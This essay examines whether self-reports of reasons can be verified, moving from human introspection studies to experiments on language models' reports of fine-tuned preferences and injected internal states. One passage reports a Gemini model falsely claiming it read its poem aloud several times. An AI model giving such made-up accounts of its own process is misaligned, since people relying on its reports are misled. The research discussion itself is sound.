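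A researcher can't tell from people's reports alone whether asking sooner gets more accurate reasons. Suppose 70 of 100 tenants say they chose their flat for its location when she asks them the same day, but only 45 of another 100 say so when she waits a week. If about 70 in each group really acted on location, the same-day answers are probably more accurate, as most people would expect. If only 40 in each group did, the delay may have improved the answers, perhaps because the first group repeated what the letting agent had just said.

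Ericsson and Simon saw a version of the problem and admitted to "something of a bootstrap operation", since they needed a model of the mind to interpret the reports that would test models of the mind. They didn't think this ruled out the method. Physicists also need a theory of the balance to weigh anything, and they test that theory along with everything else. Ericsson and Simon advised keeping the model simple and leaving out anything controversial. That is reasonable for the claim that people forget things, but it helps less with the claim that people can tell which of their thoughts influenced them, because the two sides disagree about that claim.

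Calibration is a more promising approach. We can trust a thermometer in a room whose temperature we don't know if it reads correctly in melting ice and boiling water. Likewise, a researcher could find the conditions in which people report accurately on tasks whose steps she can check, and then ask about reasons under the same conditions.

In mental arithmetic, a researcher can check the steps a person reports against the final answer. If a man working out 17 times 45 says "three hundred and twenty-five" for 7 times 45, which is 315, and then answers 775 instead of 765, both numbers are too high by 10. The researcher then has good evidence that he had 325 in mind and used it.

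The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another example, a 1978 study by Hamilton and Sanford. People judged whether pairs of letters, such as MO or RP, were in alphabetical order, and then said how they had done it. They had been quick when they said the answer came automatically, no matter how far apart the letters were. When they said they had run through part of the alphabet, the time they had taken matched the number of letters they reported. Perhaps some of them noticed that they had been slow and inferred that they had recited more letters, but the agreement is still impressive.

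I think success at such tasks carries over only a little to reasons. The wrong number in the sum changes the answer, so the researcher knows that the man used it, whereas the flat-hunter's signature looks the same whether she chose the flat for its location or its rent. The sum therefore shows that people can report the thoughts they had, but not that they can tell which of several thoughts favouring the same choice they acted on. People also don't mind admitting that they carried a 3, though they may mind admitting some of their reasons.

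Tasks that fall between the best conditions and ordinary life may be more useful. In an experiment by Speekenbrink and Shanks, people made predictions from clues that became more or less informative over time. People adapted their predictions, and their reports of how much they relied on each clue changed to match. This is closer to people knowing what they are relying on. But they were trying to be correct and had feedback to learn from, while nobody tells a tenant that she has given location the wrong weight. A researcher could design a series of such tasks, each slightly more like an ordinary choice than the last, and see where the reports start to become less accurate. The researcher still couldn't check the reports people give for ordinary choices themselves.

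### What control costs

Ecological validity is how far an experimental result holds for choices in ordinary life. Using a table of homes makes the ground truth measurable but considerably reduces ecological validity. The researchers name the nine attributes in advance, so a person only has to say how much each one counted. In ordinary life, she would first have to notice what influenced her, such as the smell in the hallway. By the end of the experiment, she has also had a hundred chances to notice how she is choosing. She won't have to live in any of the homes, and she has no one to impress.

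Each of these probably makes her reasons easier to report, and the lack of consequences may help explain why people were more accurate about imaginary homes than about real films.

Experimental control can also make people's reports look less accurate than they are. Newell and Shanks relay the example of a doctor who treats being overweight and having high blood pressure as roughly interchangeable signs, because her patients usually have both. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of each sign separately invents patients who have one without the other. The doctor relies on body weight in some cases and blood pressure in others, and truthfully says that both are very important to her. In the statistics, each sign has only a moderate influence on her judgments, so her report looks exaggerated. In a 1992 study, Reilly and Doherty found that the importance people said they gave to each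 attribute matched the statistical estimates better when the attributes went together as they do in real life.

At the other extreme, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies people during an ordinary day. He gives them a beeper that goes off at long, unpredictable intervals, and when it sounds, they note what was in their experience just before. They can't have been preparing a report, because the beep takes them by surprise, and the delay is as short as it could be. The method therefore meets many of the conditions that psychologists recommend.

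There is no way to check the answer. In 2007 Hurlburt published a book with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who is much more sceptical about such reports. They questioned the same beeper-wearer about the same moments and still disagreed about how much of her account to believe. It is hard to settle, for example, whether someone feels her feet in her shoes all day or only when she thinks about them. If she says she wasn't feeling them when the beeper went off, she may be right, or she may have immediately forgotten a faint sensation, and no instrument can show which. The beeper also captures only what is in a person's mind, which may not include her reason for what she is doing.

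The table puts the main designs in rough order, with the most controlled first.

| What people do | What the researcher can check | What is unlike ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Do a sum aloud | Whether the steps they report lead to their answer | It has a right answer and needs no motive |
| Choose homes from a table | Whether their reports match weights estimated from many choices | Imaginary homes, labelled attributes, endless repetition |
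| Judge a job applicant from a file | The average effect of each fact on a group | Nobody gets or loses a job |
| Explain a choice after a secret swap | Whether some stated reasons are false | The choice is trivial and the evidence is faked |
| Pick the best stockings in a shop | The average effect of position on a group | Identical goods, and nobody has to buy any |
| Answer a beeper during the day | Nothing independent of the report | Only the beeper |

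No design in the table combines a choice that matters to the person with a good check on why she made it.

### The decisions that researchers know least about

The best available method is hardest to apply to one-off decisions. A person emigrates or leaves a marriage once or twice in a lifetime, so researchers can't estimate what she cares about from a series of similar choices. Such decisions may also take months, and if she can't say when she made up her mind, it is unclear when "immediately afterwards" would be.

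Social decisions add another difficulty, because the people who ask for the reason often have a stake in it. A man who stops seeing an old friend will probably explain it differently to the friend, to his wife and to a psychologist. By the third telling, he may be remembering his earlier explanations rather than the decision.

When a reason is embarrassing, a researcher can't easily tell people who don't know it from people who won't admit it. Psychologists who study prejudice have faced this problem for decades. They have built tests that measure how quickly people pair black or white faces with pleasant and unpleasant words, but the results agree only weakly with what people say about their own attitudes. Some people may be unaware of a prejudice, and others may be hiding one. The best-known test also gives rather different results when the same person takes it twice, so researchers can't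 treat it as the ground truth either.

Some causes are easy to miss in any setting. The University of Colorado's *Telling More Than You Can Know*, a set of lecture notes on Nisbett and Wilson, lists several, including things that didn't happen. For example, the flat-hunter might have taken the second flat because nobody there tried to hurry her. She is unlikely to think of that unless something reminds her, and a table of attributes would not include it.

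Researchers could get closer to real decisions than they have so far. People looking for a flat online save some listings, ignore others and view a few in person, and they care about each of these small choices. With their permission, a researcher could use a few hundred such choices to estimate what matters to each person, then ask for their reasons on the day they sign a lease, when they would be explaining a decision they have to live with. The estimates would be rougher than those from an invented table, because rent and location are correlated in real listings, and the reason for the final choice would still be inferred from the earlier ones.

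## Can the problem be solved in a system whose reasons are put there by training?

Researchers have to infer people's reasons from their choices, because nobody can set in advance how much a tenant will care about her journey to work. They can set this for a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. They do it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples so that its outputs become more like them. If the examples are choices that follow certain attribute weights, the model learns to choose by roughly those weights.

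The weights can also be random. If they happen to make the model prefer a noisy flat to a quiet one, a guess based on common sense will be wrong.

A model's "report" here is just the text it produces when someone asks about its choices. The experiments don't depend on whether the model is conscious.

### Choosing condos as Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted the study of people choosing homes and films for two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their first experiment worked like this:

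1. The researchers pick 100 characters and give each a different kind of choice. Macbeth always chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators.
2. A computer draws five random weights for each character, from −100 to 100, for attributes such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. A negative weight means that the character prefers less of something.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on 50 choices by each character, all of which follow the weights exactly. The weights themselves never appear in the examples.
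4. The model makes 50 new choices for each character. From these, the researchers estimate the weights it is really using.
5. In separate conversations, the researchers show the model more pairs of options and ask how heavily it is weighing each attribute. They tell it not to say which option it would choose.

Because the conversations are separate, the model can't infer its weights from its earlier choices, as the flat-hunter could from her saved listings.

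The researchers then tried to improve the reports by fine-tuning the models on correct reports for half of the characters. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. They also tested the models on 100 new characters, for whom the models used whatever preferences they already had.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The random weights and the weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
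| The weights the model used and those it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The weights the model used and those reported by a copy without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Used and reported weights, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Used and reported weights for new characters, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Used and reported weights for new characters, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

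The fine-tuning mostly worked, since the models' choices closely followed the random weights. The researchers scored the reports against the weights the models used, not the ones the computer had drawn. That is the right standard, because a model that has only half learned to prefer low ceilings should report a mild preference.

Correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 are moderate, but general knowledge of what people like can't explain them, because the copies without the fine-tuning had the same knowledge and their reports were almost unrelated to the weights.

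It is harder to say what the training in self-report improved. The training may partly have taught the models how to use the scale. A model might report a weight of 80 for noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the correct answer is −80 because the character hates it. After seeing enough correct reports with negative numbers, the model could get the sign right without having any more information about its choices. The results for new characters are also weaker evidence than the rest, because those preferences weren't random and a model could guess some of them from common sense.

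Plunkett and colleagues point out that the highest correlation they knew of for people was 0.80, and that the trained models came close to it. The comparison is loose, because the models' figures appear to pool all 100 characters instead of averaging a separate correlation for each. Unlike the people, the models had also been trained on questions with the correct answers attached.

### Recalling a preference

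Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result on the subject, but they don't think it shows that the models were observing their own decisions. Fine-tuning might have changed how the model chooses for Macbeth and also stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings". The model could then report the preference correctly by retrieving the fact, without access to how it makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves.

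Two of them, Morris and Plunkett, later named this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025). It happens when an experimenter's change to a system causes a correct report without acting through the state the report describes. Their example is a model fine-tuned to take risks. If it lost its tendency to take risks, it might still report being risk-seeking, because it had stored that description separately.

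People can do this too. The man pressing buttons for red and blue shapes could do it by remembering his instructions. Morris and Plunkett describe someone who has read a popular psychology book and correctly guesses that he is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. He has learned that people generally do this, but he hasn't noticed himself doing it.

Unlike the man with the button, the model was never told the weights in words, so if it has a stored description of them, it must have formed one from the examples. This is plausible, because a person who read 50 of Macbeth's choices might well conclude that he likes high ceilings. The examples also asked the model to imagine being Macbeth, so an accurate report may show only that it has learned about a character, whose tastes a reader could describe without introspecting.

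The copy without the fine-tuning is therefore a fairly weak outside comparison, since it had no information about how Macbeth chooses. A fairer one would be a second model that reads Macbeth's choices and estimates his weights. Singh and colleagues note that anyone who can collect the model's choices can estimate the weights, which is how the researchers got their own figures.

### Is it enough that the state caused the report?

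Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They apply this criterion to two cases.

Comșa and Shanahan asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The answer included the claim that the model had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. They think the description most likely imitates what human writers say about their work, so it fails their test.

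The other case is a model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The model has no direct access to the setting. But a high temperature makes its text more erratic, so the model can use the text as evidence when someone asks whether the temperature is high or low. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the answer.

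By the definition used here, this is not introspection, because anyone who read the text could draw the same conclusion. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, make this objection with the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can say correctly that he has a fever, and the fever caused his answer, but he read it off the thermometer. To count a report as introspection, they require it to come from a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same computation or less.

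They also repeated the temperature test with four newer models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same sentence and prompt, and they did no better than chance at either.

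A comparison with another model is only as good as the match between the two. Researchers can match models much more closely than people, because they can train two that differ only in the random numbers they start from.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) studied 21 models, comparing such near-twins as well as less similar pairs. They showed each model two sentences that differed by a word or so, only one of them grammatical. They used the model's internal probabilities to determine which sentence it was more likely to produce, and took that as the ground truth. They then asked the model in words which sentence was better. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-twin. A second experiment, on which word should come next, gave the same result.

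These models had no special training in reporting on themselves, and a preference between two sentences is not a reason for acting. Still, this is a better observer comparison than anyone has managed with people. It also shows why the comparison needs a fair outsider, because the models predicted themselves somewhat better than they predicted very different models, and a researcher who had made only that comparison could have mistaken the difference for introspection.

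### Two models that choose alike

If a stored description and a report that depends on the preference itself both give the right answer, an outsider can't tell them apart. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore looked inside the model. They call a report "faithful" if it is accurate, and "grounded" if the process it describes causes it. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both.

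They repeated the Macbeth experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose internal workings anyone can inspect, and found that accurate choices came long before accurate reports. The researchers saved copies of a large model at different stages of its training:

| | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the random weights and those the model used | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between the weights the model used and those it reported | 0.25 | 0.83 |

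The researchers had never trained either copy to report anything. Some smaller models learned to choose well but tended to report the opposite of what they did, and the researchers can't explain why.

A model of this kind processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The large model has 64 layers. When the researchers removed, layer by layer, what the two copies had learned, they found that the late copy stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than the other copy did. They suspect that the parts of the network that put things into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough.

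To test this, they took a 40-layer model that chose well but reported its weights badly, and confined its training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. With this restriction, it reported its weights much more accurately. Evidently, a preference can control a model's choices from a part of the model that its reports can't draw on, much as the split-brain patient's speaking half never received the snow scene.

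The researchers then asked whether they could identify the accurate reporters without reading the reports:

1. They train the early and the late copy further on the same choices by one new character.
2. They keep the pair if both models choose well and only the one built on the late copy reports accurately. They repeat this with other characters until they have 32 pairs.
3. For each model, they estimate how much each newly trained part contributes to choosing, and how much it contributes to reporting.
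4. They compare the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. As a check, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the training's effect.

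This is good evidence that choices and reports have more in common in the accurate models. But all 32 accurate reporters came from one late copy and all 32 inaccurate ones from one early copy, so something else that changed between the two could explain part of the difference. The scores also overlap too much to classify individual models. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with accurate reports and a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reaches the right answer through a process unrelated to its choices.

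Even if a model's choices and reports have the same cause, the reports could still come from recall. Suppose training stored one record of Macbeth's tastes, which the model uses both to choose for him and to describe him. Its choices and reports would then depend on the same parts of the network. But the man who was told to press the left button for red also uses one memory both to follow the instruction and to recite it later. So the experiment makes it less likely that accurate models store a separate description that could stay the same if the preference changed, but it doesn't show that they observe themselves deciding.

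### Altering a state directly

A researcher can avoid stored descriptions by changing the model's state during the test, so that the model has had no chance to learn about the change. Jack Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models. When he added a pattern associated with a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought, the model sometimes said that it did.

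In a comment on Morris and Plunkett's post, a reader doubted that such an answer requires the model to recognise anything. He imagined a playwright who will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" into his play. In the next scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks if she feels anything, so the playwright has her say "yes" and describe an aardvark. An injected concept might likewise push a model towards saying "yes" because this leads to a sentence about the concept. Lindsey tried a new prompt that let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and got similar results. The reader thought this was decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but wanted more experiments.

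Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, use a task with less room for this. The model reads a text with ten labelled words. The researchers either add a concept pattern to the model's internal activity at one of these words or leave the activity alone, without changing the text. The model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers score only the first thing it would output, so it can't use its own answer as evidence. It also has no chance to talk about the concept, because the answer is only a label or "none".

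| | Qwen3 | LLaMA 3.1 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right word after a change | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Answered "none" when there was no change | 89% | 63% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The results depended heavily on the labels, though. With the digits in shuffled order, LLaMA answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without a change. The researchers also used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the figures for a random concept would probably be lower.

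The researchers traced the answers to two small groups of components inside each model, one that affects whether the model reports a change at all and one that affects which word it names. When they redirected the second group to a different word, that word became the most common answer in all three models. So the answers depend on the model's internal state, which the text alone would not reveal.

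What these reports depend on is less clear. Singh and colleagues suspect that in tests like Lindsey's, models respond to anything unusual. They added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had seemed able to detect injected thoughts often reported one in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered the prompt as a possible cause, the models couldn't reliably tell the two situations apart.

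Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual internal state *is* a kind of introspection, provided that the report depends on the state and the text gives no clue. They also found that random patterns of the same strength did not lead the models to the right word, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance. Singh and colleagues want more than this, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and they doubt that following such a rule would amount to monitoring oneself. For testing reports, it matters more that a reader of the text could not have known the answer.

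### Which demands do these designs meet?

| | Did the system act on the reason? | Can researchers establish this without its report? | Have they ruled out other routes to the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights (Plunkett and colleagues) | Roughly | Yes | Common sense and looking back at its choices, but not recall |
| Paired models (Atkinson and colleagues) | Roughly | Yes | Also makes a separate stored description less likely, at least for groups |
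| Altered states (Zou and colleagues) | No | Yes, for the change itself | Yes, for an outsider who sees only the text |

The word "roughly" is needed partly because some philosophers would deny that a language model acts for reasons at all. But the training does make its choices depend on ceiling height, and a researcher can confirm this by changing only the ceiling height. More importantly, the researchers asked about weights, not about the reason for any particular choice. The altered state, like the current that makes a woman's hand go up, is even further from being a reason, because the model doesn't do anything in light of it.

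Language models have made it easier to deal with the conflict between knowing someone's reason and making it hard to guess, though they haven't removed it. Suppose the training has worked perfectly, and Macbeth's weights are 90 for high ceilings and 0 for quiet, while Thor, who now chooses condos too, has 0 for high ceilings and 90 for quiet. Both choose a condo that is quieter and has higher ceilings than the alternative. A researcher could ask the model for the reason in each case, and an outsider who saw only the two condos would have no basis for giving different answers. This is the bookshop experiment without the doubt about which fact made the difference. To deal with recall, the researcher could then swap the two weights inside the model, without any further examples, and see whether its explanations changed along with its choices. None of these experiments did this, and researchers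 may not be able to edit a model precisely enough to do it.

If a model passed, that would prove that a fair test of this kind is possible, but not that people could pass one. Nobody can install a random preference in a person without her noticing, and if a researcher taught her one through hundreds of examples, she would probably work out the rule and put it into words. The accuracy of a model's reports also seems to depend on details such as which layer stores a preference, and nobody knows whether anything in the brain corresponds to this. In the paired experiment, even two copies of the same model led to opposite conclusions about whether a system that chooses well can say how it chooses.
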